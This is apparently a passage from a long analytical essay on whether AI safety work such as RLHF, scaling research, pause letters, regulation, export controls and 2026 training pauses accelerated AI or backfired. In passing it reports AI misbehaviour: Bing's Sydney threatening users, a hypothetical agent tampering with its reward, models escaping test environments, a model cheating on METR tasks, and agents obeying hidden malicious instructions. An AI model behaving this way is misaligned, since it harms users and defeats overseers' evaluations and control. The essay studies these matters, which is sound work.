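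Christiano gave several reasons for such a small number. Imitating good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF, so RLHF had not yet added much revenue. It would matter more later, but somebody would almost certainly have developed it by then. Safety researchers were also a small share of the field and weren't trying to speed it up, so he expected them to account for a small share of its progress. That last reason is a sensible starting assumption, but it isn't specific to RLHF, and Christiano accepted that the details of a case could overturn it.

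Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, estimated that ChatGPT had done as much to speed up AI as $10 billion of extra investment in capability research, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion and guessed that $50 billion to $125 billion of it depended on which products took off. His $10 billion estimate for ChatGPT equals 8 to 20 percent of that portion.

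Christiano first objected that people were crediting so many events with large effects that the total would far exceed all actual investment. Another commenter answered that counterfactual effects can add up to more than the whole. For example, if neither of two founders would have started a company without the other, each can claim credit for the entire company.

The two men then found that they disagreed less than they had thought. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised total investment by 2 to 5 percent, and estimated that its release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka thought the extra money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment does, so he counted each dollar as three to five dollars of ordinary AI investment. He also allowed for a small chance of a much larger effect on the race, and estimated 8 to 16 weeks, which is two to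 sixteen times Christiano's figure.

Both figures are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka attributed at least half of the effect to RLHF, while Christiano thought supervised fine-tuning on good conversations would have produced a very similar effect.

OpenAI sold text-davinci-002, which it had fine-tuned on answers that people rated highly, and later text-davinci-003, which was trained with full RLHF. Christiano had seen direct comparisons of the two that found a real but modest improvement. One regular user thought the big jump came earlier, between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002. But the two models may also have differed in their other training data. Text-davinci-002 already relied on people's ratings, so if that counts as part of the safety researchers' method, part of the earlier jump may count too.

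The other comparison is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney and threatened and insulted users in February 2023. Relying on an outside writer's guess about how Microsoft trained it, Habryka believed that the company had used the next best method after RLHF and ended up with a product it couldn't sell. Another commenter replied that Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not, which suggests that Microsoft had simply trained it badly. Still, Habryka was probably right that a company's public chatbot has to cope with thousands of people trying to make it misbehave, an ability that average scores on ordinary tasks don't measure.

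Habryka also argued that no other leading laboratory had set up RLHF in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, except Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. The gap was actually about two and a half years, which strengthens his argument. DeepMind is a partial counterexample. In September 2022 it described Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human feedback, but Irving, a senior author of that work, had come from OpenAI. Christiano thought that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would otherwise have done the RLHF work or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away if someone had persuaded him that RLHF would speed up AI.

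Nearly everyone who developed RLHF early was connected to the safety field, which makes Christiano's estimate of a few days look low. But this doesn't show how long other companies would have taken to develop it once they saw that chatbots could make money, because they had little reason to try before then.

### Scaling research and GPT-3

In the replies to his post, Christiano wrote that the main argument that people like him had a negative impact came from safety-minded people helping to train language models at all, rather than from RLHF. Ellen makes the same argument against Amodei's team.

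In Karen Hao's account, a safety project became a reason to build more capable models. Amodei wanted to try human feedback on something less artificial than a video game, and he needed a language model that could hold a meaningful conversation. GPT-1 was too weak, so his safety researchers joined Alec Radford in training larger models, up to GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters.

In January 2020 the team published its work on scaling laws, formulas that predict how a language model improves with more data, parameters and computing power. Ten times the computing power reduced the model's prediction error by about 11 percent, and the trend held over many orders of magnitude. A company could therefore estimate how well a larger model would perform before paying to train it. Most of Anthropic's seven founders co-wrote the paper. Ellen grants that it revealed nothing dangerous in itself, but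 says it drew competitors towards scaling when its authors should have wanted to slow things down.

Irving also spread the idea when he joined DeepMind in October 2019 and circulated a memo from OpenAI that argued for scaling up language models. According to Hao, DeepMind then put more resources into that approach because of GPT-3. This is decent evidence that safety researchers spread the knowledge. But as the previous section explained, Baidu had published a similar finding in 2017, and estimates of how long Google would have taken to build its own GPT-3 range from about half a year to several years.

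Ellen's critics have made two main replies. One is that if people who worry about AI refuse to do this work, people who don't worry will do it instead, with only a small delay. This argument is fair for a single engineer choosing a job, but weaker for a team that persuaded its company to use ten thousand chips at once.

The other reply is the overhang argument from the section on formal models, that building large models early, while chips were scarce, avoided a more sudden jump later. Christiano wrote that this effect seemed real in hindsight, and he guessed that it outweighed all the extra safety research that slower AI progress would have allowed. Ellen answers that early scaling also increased the supply of hardware, because chip companies produce more when demand rises. Nvidia's enormous expansion of production after ChatGPT supports Ellen. Nobody has published an estimate that compares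 the two effects.

A commenter who defended safety-minded people at leading companies conceded that releasing GPT-3 had clearly accelerated AI and had no direct safety benefit, but he thought the indirect benefits made up for it.

### What safety benchmarks measure

Companies often cite benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, as evidence that their safety work succeeded. If more capable models automatically get better safety scores, some of that success is an illusion. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested on a large scale whether safety scores rise with capability.

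They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as school mathematics and medical knowledge. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. This combination captured about 71 percent of the variation and gave each model a single capability score. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and measured how well the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 percent means the same order, and −100 percent means the reverse order, with the most capable model ranked least safe.

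For comparison, scores on two American college-entrance mathematics tests correlate at about 82 percent. Ren and colleagues counted correlations under 40 percent as low. In the table, a higher score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
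| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, meant for experiments on supervising AI | 78% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups | 33% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that elicit harmful answers | −31% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Not seeking power in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not just agreeing with the user | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

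The 2024 paper "Safetywashing" concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks it examined largely measured capability. A company could train a bigger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety, which the paper called safetywashing. It also suggested that researchers had an incentive to describe capability work as safety work when applying for grants.

How closely calibration tracks accuracy can depend on the formula used to measure calibration. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 percent of the time when it claims to be 70 percent sure. Suppose one model always claims 60 percent confidence and is right 60 percent of the time, while another always claims 95 percent and is right 95 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but on the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, the first gets 0.24 and the second 0.05, because the score also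 depends on accuracy. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1 percent for a measure that leaves accuracy out.

These results don't show that safety research made models more capable. A method that makes one model more truthful may add nothing to its general ability, even if truthfulness and ability rise together across models. Similarly, taller children in a primary school read better because height and reading both improve with age, but a reading lesson doesn't make a child taller. The study does weaken the evidence that safety research has been beneficial. If a safety team's main achievement is a better score on TruthfulQA, ordinary scaling might have produced it anyway.

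Ren and colleagues also compared models ranging from one with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, which has well over a hundred billion. Such a wide range tends to strengthen correlations, because the smallest models do badly at almost everything.

More recent work has found weaker links. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared newer models and found a correlation of only 8 percent between capability and resistance to jailbreaks across 21 models. That test was too easy to reveal much, since 11 of the 22 models refused every harmful request. The more informative result is that models with similar capability differed in safety depending on which company made them. After adjusting for capability, differences between companies accounted for roughly a third of the variation on one safety measure and more than half on the other. Among models from the same company, capability was a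 poor guide to safety.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by using software tools), reports that training aimed specifically at safety reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than growth in capability would predict. The vulnerabilities include obeying malicious instructions hidden in what the agents read. This finding suggests that developers can improve safety separately from capability.

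### Interpretability, test sets and automated research

Interpretability research tries to work out how a model arrives at its answers. Understanding a system should help people improve it, and capability researchers have borrowed directly from this work at least once. In 2022, researchers designing an alternative to the transformer used a test task from Anthropic's work on how transformers learn from context. Ellen thinks interpretability could help build more powerful AI, but also says it has not got past mapping small parts of models under artificial conditions. If that is right, it can't have sped up AI much. Ellen's main complaint is that publicity about the research made scaling look safer than it was.

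Safety researchers also build test sets that AI companies use to compete. GPQA was designed to be so hard that non-experts couldn't check the answers, so that researchers could study how people might supervise an AI that knows more than they do. Companies now quote GPQA scores to show how capable their models are, and *Safety, or Just Capability?* also uses GPQA to measure capability. GPQA probably sped up AI only a little, because developers already had plenty of other hard questions to compete on.

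Christiano favours building small examples of an AI turning against its overseers so that people can study them. One commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* objected that the more closely a demonstration resembles the real danger, the more it needs the abilities that make future systems dangerous. In the commenter's example, Alice trains an agent that learns to tamper with the source of its reward, and she stops this by punishing obvious attempts. Bob replies that her fix would fail with a stronger agent, which would learn how to tamper while exploring innocently. To test his claim, they would have to build that stronger agent.

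The same difficulty applies to scalable oversight, the search for ways people can supervise systems that outperform them. Ren and colleagues found that its usual test sets measured almost nothing but capability, and that people increasingly used the term for methods that simply make a model better at mathematics. Automated alignment research, in which AI systems do the safety research, probably has the most potential for spillover, because a system that can plan and run alignment experiments can also run experiments on making models more powerful. But companies want automated researchers for commercial reasons anyway, so much of this work would happen without safety teams. Those teams would be responsible for a speed-up only if their work got such systems built sooner.

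### A spillover estimate for RLHF

The dispute over RLHF supplies enough numbers for a rough calculation. Let *E* be the number of months in which the field had the technique, *R* the number of those months in which somebody else would have supplied it, and *s* the share of the field's progress that depended on it. The technique then brings powerful AI forward by

*m* = (*E* − *R*) × *s*

months. Take the two years that began with InstructGPT in January 2022, so *E* is 24. If another team would have had an equally good method by April 2022, *R* is 21 and the net head start is three months. This is close to Christiano's view that somebody would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. If rivals had needed until January 2023, *R* is 12 and the head start is a year, which is closer to Habryka's view.

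The extra investment can serve as a proxy for *s*. Christiano accepted 2 to 5 percent. Habryka's $10 billion, multiplied by three to five, is 6 to 25 percent of the totals he gave.

| Share of progress (*s*) | Head start of 3 months | Head start of 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 days | 1 week |
| 5% | 5 days | 2 to 3 weeks |
| 15% | 2 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 25% | 3 weeks | 13 weeks |

The low end matches Christiano's estimate of a few days, and the high end falls within Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks. The figures are probably too high, because they are based on the assumptions that RLHF was responsible for everything ChatGPT did and that 5 percent more money produces 5 percent more progress.

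The remaining question is whether the speed-up outweighed the safety benefit. Replacement reduces both, as the first section explained. Let *b* be the number of percentage points by which each month of head start lowers the chance of catastrophe, and let *r*, as before, be the number of points that each lost month adds. The benefit is (*E* − *R*) × *b* and the harm is (*E* − *R*) × *s* × *r*. The head start appears in both, so it cancels, and RLHF backfires if

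*s* × *r* > *b*.

Replacement therefore changes the size of the effect but not its direction. Another reply to Christiano said that his work was neutral if others would have done RLHF anyway and harmful if they wouldn't. He answered that doing something sooner has both drawbacks and benefits, which have to be compared. The formula supports him, but it needs one correction in his favour. He thought that others might have settled for a cruder method, in which case they would not have provided all of the benefit.

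The next table gives the smallest monthly benefit, in percentage points, at which RLHF breaks even. The lower value of *r* is the invented one from the first section, and the higher one comes from Gan's model of the AI race.

| Share of progress (*s*) | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.004 | 0.04 |
| 5% | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 15% | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| 25% | 0.05 | 0.5 |

A year's head start would have to reduce the chance of catastrophe by only about 0.05 percentage points with the lowest inputs, but by six points with the highest. Six points is a large reduction to expect from a method that its inventor considered a first step.

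Nobody has measured *b*, but Christiano made a concession that lowers it. He had wanted RLHF early so that researchers could start on the harder methods that build on it, but those methods needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. He admitted that researchers could have waited and worked on something else in the meantime. In Ellen's view, *b* is about zero. For people who prefer an earlier arrival, *r* is negative and the speed-up counts as a further benefit.

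The same calculation gives much larger numbers for scaling. If GPT-3 came 6 to 36 months early, and half of the field's later progress depended on it (an invented share), it brought powerful AI forward by 3 to 18 months. If the field would have made up half of any delay because of the overhang, the range falls to 1.5–9 months. Even the bottom of that range is above most estimates for RLHF, and GPT-3 had less direct safety benefit to offset the acceleration.

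Scaling is therefore the strongest case of acceleration in the research record, but it is doubtful as a case of spillover from safety work. RLHF came out of safety research, whereas the GPT-3 team set out to build the largest language model it could, and several of its leaders hoped to make the model safe afterwards.

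## Whether AI moved faster after warnings, letters and rules

Some claims that AI safety work backfired rest mostly on timing. Campaigners publish a warning or a legislator proposes a rule, AI then improves faster or attracts more money, and a critic concludes that the warning or the rule was responsible. Such a claim is convincing only if the change began after the event, with enough time in between for the supposed mechanism to work, and nothing else from the same months explains the change just as well.

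### The pause letter

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. No leading laboratory announced a pause. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced xAI on 12 July. By Stanford University's count, private investors put $25.2 billion into generative AI in 2023, almost eight times as much as in 2022.

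The letter could have caused this in two ways. Its famous warning that systems stronger than GPT-4 might be uncontrollable also gave investors a reason to think such systems were possible. A pause by the leading developers would also have benefited anyone trying to catch up.

xAI is poor evidence for either, because Musk started it before the letter. The Information reported on 27 February that he was approaching researchers about a rival to ChatGPT, and he registered the company in Nevada on 9 March. He signed a call for others to stop while he was preparing to compete with them. That reflects badly on him, but it doesn't make the letter a cause of his company.

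The investment boom had also begun before the letter. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023. On 24 May, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, forecast quarterly revenue of $11 billion, about 50% more than in the previous quarter. That was nine weeks after the letter and nearly six months after ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT had 100 million users, and its popularity explains the orders for chips much better than a letter asking the buyers to stop.

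A Bloomberg columnist wrote in The Irish Times' *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* (2024) that the letter "got nowhere", which is a futility claim and a fair description of the following year. The columnist also declared that the AI safety movement had died in May 2024, which now looks wrong. In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's SpaceXAI supported him. But defenders of the letter can't credit it with this change just because the change came three and a half years later.

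### Altman's dismissal

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered him a job, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him there. Late on 21 November the company agreed to take him back. Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove him, lost their board seats.

The backfire claim is that directors whose duty was to put the mission ahead of profit used their power once, lost, and left OpenAI with fewer restraints. Sutskever left the company in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team he had co-led on controlling superhuman AI. In October, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion. Sutskever had meanwhile founded a competing laboratory, Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion within three months without a product.

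It isn't clear that Altman's dismissal was a safety measure. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal was not caused by concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later said that Altman had repeatedly misled the directors, including about the company's safety processes, and that they learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. By her account, the board was trying to recover its ability to oversee him, which is at least partly a safety aim.

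Investors were already negotiating to buy OpenAI shares at a valuation of about $86 billion before the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and they went ahead afterwards. Reuters reported during the crisis that OpenAI had a project called Q* that could solve some mathematical problems. So the company was already working on AI that reasons, which became its next big advance. The crisis probably weakened the board, but nothing in the record suggests that it led OpenAI to produce any particular model sooner.

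### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and answer in court if they broke the rules and a catastrophe followed. OpenAI, Meta, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz objected. After the bill was amended, Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

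Since the bill never took effect, it could only have sped up AI through politics, and the argument is that it frightened the industry into organising. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a campaign fund with more than $100 million to spend against politicians who favour strict AI rules. The House of Representatives had by then passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Amodei has made a general version of the same argument, warning in an earlier essay, according to Quartz, that overreaching rules invite backlash and "safety theater".

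But Washington had turned away from AI safety rules before the veto of SB 1047. A columnist declared the safety movement dead in May 2024, just after Senate leaders published plans for heavy federal support of AI research and for keeping America's lead over China. The idea that nations must drop safety rules to win the AI race had been spreading since 2022, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). Supporters of the ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that without it the United States would lose to China. Donald Trump's election in November 2024 also mattered, and SB 1047 decided few people's votes.

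The backlash also fell short of its aim. The Senate removed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. On 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Amodei cited it as a template for other laws. The fight over SB 1047 may have prevented a tougher law or helped a weaker one pass, and the dates are consistent with either explanation.

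### Warnings as advertising

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a seller's claims about a product and then warns of its power. In *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, Sharma (2024) applies the idea to software that supposedly reads emotions or detects criminality from a face, which he thinks cannot work at all. Campaigners who attack such software only for bias imply that an unbiased version would be fine.

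Rules can also promote the technology they regulate. The first draft of the European Union's AI Act mainly required companies to tell people when they were using emotion recognition. Campaigners objected that this weak rule risked legitimising a practice with little scientific basis, and they won a stronger one. The final Act banned emotion recognition at work and in schools, with exceptions for police.

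The argument that warnings are hype is harder to apply to the most capable AI systems, because these do work. An accurate warning about what a system can do may still attract investors, but they haven't fallen for hype. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings get it "accused of hype". Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) sets Amodei's call for a slowdown beside Anthropic's preparations for a stock market listing and its talk of a $30 trillion market.

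Anthropic's share price has since provided a small test. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that the company would delay its next model to improve safety. The shares rose 15.9 percent that day, to $106.45, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (WPXI). Nolan (2026) also reported the jump in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

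A one-day rise is weak evidence that investors reward caution. Economists who study announcements subtract the movement of the rest of the market, so if other AI shares had risen 10 percent that day, the announcement could account for only about 6 points. Some of the rise may also have been a recovery, since AI shares had been falling sharply and, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), Anthropic's had dropped below their offer price of $83 the week before. A higher share price also doesn't immediately speed up research, because Anthropic had already collected its $81 billion from the listing and gets no more unless it sells more shares.

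The longer history also suggests that warnings were not a large cause of investment. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had been warning about AI for years, and their warnings may have inspired some founders. But most investors waited for a product, and investment surged after ChatGPT was released.

A safety report can also speed up competitors by showing them how to go faster. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the evidence risked handing others a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating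 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

McCandlish also said the material was commercially sensitive, and outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The people doing the safety work saw a possible spillover and prevented some of it, but this weakened the public evidence.

### What the trend lines can show

AI progress sped up around 2024, at least on standard tests. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines models' scores on many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. The time horizon rose from under four minutes for GPT-4 to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which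 METR evaluated in March 2026.

| Measure | Earlier pace | Later pace |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on Epoch's index | About 8 points a year before April 2024 | About 15 points a year afterwards |
| METR's time horizon | Doubled about every 7 months, 2019–2025 | Doubled every 3 to 4 months since 2024 |
| Anthropic's models, on its own version of Epoch's index | The rate from March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9 times that rate since October 2025 |

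METR's time-horizon estimates are getting less reliable as models improve. METR doesn't trust values above 16 hours from its old set of tasks, and METR (2026) found in June that the result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and that some abilities were still growing exponentially. But METR's staff judged none of the new AI tests that models designed to be useful.

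Epoch dates the change of pace to April 2024, which was 13 months after the pause letter, five months after Altman's dismissal, two months after Wiener introduced SB 1047 and five months before the veto. Nobody knows how long any of these events would take to affect benchmark scores, and raising money, installing chips and training a model can take a year and a half.

Suppose a critic accepts any delay of up to 18 months between an event and its effect. The letter could then explain a change of pace until September 2024, the dismissal until May 2025, and the veto until March 2026. At least one of the three could explain a change in any month of those three years, so a change during that time is not evidence for any of them.

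In the same period, companies also began using reinforcement learning to train models to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI previewed the first well-known model of this kind, o1, in September 2024. According to Newsroom America's summary, reinforcement learning produced the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Computing power grew too. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta increased their combined yearly capital spending from roughly $150 billion in 2023 to more than $400 billion in 2025, much of it on AI data centres.

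The pace rose by about 7 points a year. If *W* is the part due to warnings and the political reaction to them, *T* the part due to new training methods and *C* the part due to computing power, then

*W* + *T* + *C* = 7.

The index would look the same whether *W* were 0 or 3. Even the best rival explanation doesn't fit perfectly, because o1 came out five months after the change. But Epoch estimates the date of the change from a small number of leading models, and it could easily be off by a few months.

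The index is a little more informative about SB 1047. If the industry's political response had sped AI up, the best score should have risen faster some time after the veto. In Epoch's later figures, the best score rose about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026, almost the same rate as before.

Chinese developers are a rough comparison group, because they learned the same techniques but Californian legislators and OpenAI's board had no authority over them. Epoch found that since 2023 the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. This fairly stable lag means the two groups improved at similar speeds, which suggests a shared cause. The comparison is imperfect because Chinese companies copy American methods and would inherit part of any American speed-up.

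The Indian Express reports that METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to another cause, the company's use of AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speedup. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes all developers' models.

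In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a single jump with otherwise no change in pace, though someone looking only at public models could still argue for it. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, on real work inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI handles reliably has grown far more slowly than METR's chart implies. Experts disagree so much about the size of the acceleration that no one can isolate the effect of a letter.

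### Chip export controls on China

The export controls are a better case because the US government imposed them on one country on a known date, and analysts can count chips. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them. It tightened the limits a year later because Nvidia had designed a chip, the H800, that fell just within them.

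The department justified the controls by citing military uses and surveillance, so they are only partly AI safety work. Some people who worry about AI supported them because a country with a longer lead has more time to be careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he would also limit China's remote access to data centres.

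Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called US export controls on chips a failure in May 2025. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent and the controls had driven Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Huang has a motive to criticize the controls because Nvidia loses sales to them, but some evidence supports his claim. China put 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, into a third national chip fund in 2024. In 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China, even after the US government allowed its sale again.

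China would have done some of this anyway. It set up its first national chip fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency an official goal in 2015, and Huawei launched its Ascend 910 AI chip in 2019. The controls probably accelerated a programme that already existed.

The controls were meant to limit China's computing power, so greater self-reliance isn't the opposite of their aim. China's domestic chip industry can grow while its total computing power shrinks.

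| | American chips | Chinese chips | China's total computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without controls | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| With controls | 15 | 25 | 40 |

Chinese output is five times higher and China depends much less on American suppliers, but it has 60 percent less computing power. By that last measure, the controls would backfire only if Chinese factories more than replaced the lost imports.

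In 2025 they were far from that. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the controls, told Congress in June that Huawei would make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who had worked on technology policy in the Biden administration, estimated that Huawei produced about 5 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia, and that this would fall to 2 percent by 2027 because Nvidia was improving faster. Both men had reasons to defend the controls. Smuggling and shell companies also weakened the rules. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, unknowingly made more than two million Ascend components for Huawei.

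A subtler argument is that scarcity made Chinese companies more efficient. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips in late 2024 and published its methods for anyone to use. It said the computing costs of the final run were $5.6 million. The break-even calculation from the seat-belt case applies here. If controls cut a company's computing power by a share *c*, scarcity has to make the company more than 1/(1 − *c*) times as efficient as it would otherwise have been for the controls to speed it up. For the 60 percent cut above, the threshold is two and a half times.

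A shortage of chips may have helped DeepSeek somewhat, but companies with plenty of chips also look for more efficient methods, because these let them train stronger models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the ban helped him.

The size of the gap between American and Chinese models depends on the measure. Abiri cites a fall from 9 to 2 percent in the thirteen months to early 2025, based on a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Once both answers are good enough, extra ability wins few votes, so this gap can close even if the Chinese models are as many months behind as before. Epoch's average lag of seven months shows much less catching up. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve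 months ahead.

The strongest downloadable models are now mostly Chinese, and they also trail the leading models. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 in September 2026, while Xiaomi reported 46 for its own open model and slightly less for two Chinese rivals.

The controls seem to have sped up Chinese chipmaking without giving China more computing power or an obvious lead in models, which fits a partial offset of their intended effect. They may also have been nearly futile, since nobody knows how large the gap between the countries would have been without them. If Chinese companies had more total computing power than they could have bought from Nvidia, that would suggest a true reversal, but there is no evidence of this so far.

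### The pauses and delays of 2026

If safety work only ever accelerated AI, companies wouldn't hold models back because of it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both did.

| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its newest models | About two weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
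| OpenAI, September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved, with a successor out by late November |
| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new advanced models | While safety measures catch up |

OpenAI acted after its models got out of their test environments. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company paused training in August and shifted resources towards safety. The September pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI used this pause to have AI agents attack its defences, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October.

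Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra delayed OpenAI less than it might seem. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the decision to 28 September, and Mowshowitz's *AI #196* mentions that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by Thanksgiving. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) records that the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose 77 percent from January to September, growing faster after July.

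Amodei says Anthropic's delay wasn't a response to an incident. Pretraining for its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, was due to begin in November and will now start in January at the earliest. Diario TI reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work and that more than a hundred more will follow. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that the company had been releasing new models in recent months.

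On METR's central estimate, Anthropic made almost two years of progress at its old pace in the year to October 2026, or about eleven extra months. At the current pace, six weeks of work achieves what used to take about two and a half months. Even if all work had stopped, the six-week delay would have offset only about a quarter of the year's extra progress, and most work continued. Rivals also kept training, so the delay to powerful AI in general is shorter still, and some of it may disappear through the overhang effect.

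Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help develop the next one. This could matter more, since METR thinks AI's help is the main cause of the speed-up. The Indian Express lists three internal models that finished training between July and October, roughly one every six weeks. At that pace, a 14-day wait would keep each new model out of this work for about a third of the time until the next one arrived. Amodei recommends a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models. With a wait that long, the next model would often be ready before the wait ended.

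These delays need the same scrutiny as the claims of acceleration. Any company whose software broke into other organisations might stop for legal and commercial reasons, even without a safety movement. Karpf also observed that Anthropic was winning the race, which suggests a motive, since a slower race suits whoever is in front. Still, the evidence for the delays is better than a date on a trend line, because the companies named the training they stopped, gave reasons and published the dates on which it restarted or might restart.

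The delays must be weighed against the speed the same companies add. Amodei concedes in his second essay that "being ahead also accelerates the field", although he believes that Anthropic's influence on other companies' safety practices outweighs this. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice and tell the firms they turned down, those firms soon take an interest in it. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's racing induces others to race, and that Anthropic could encourage good practice from second place. Amodei agrees that this would work, but less powerfully. Neither says by how many months Anthropic's lead has sped up the field, so nobody can yet say whether a six-week delay makes up for it.

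## Experiments and incidents in which a safety measure itself did harm

Safety work can also backfire in the strict sense, by making AI less safe. This is easier to observe than acceleration because researchers can train several copies of a model that differ in one respect and see which behaves worst.

### Warnings in the training data

A language model learns about the world from its training data. That data includes novels and film plots about AI systems that deceive people, seize power or resist being switched off, as well as safety researchers' papers warning about such systems. When a developer then instructs the model to act as an AI assistant, the model may behave the way these texts describe AI behaving. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025) and warned against the "dark irony" of people creating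 evil AI because they had worried about it.

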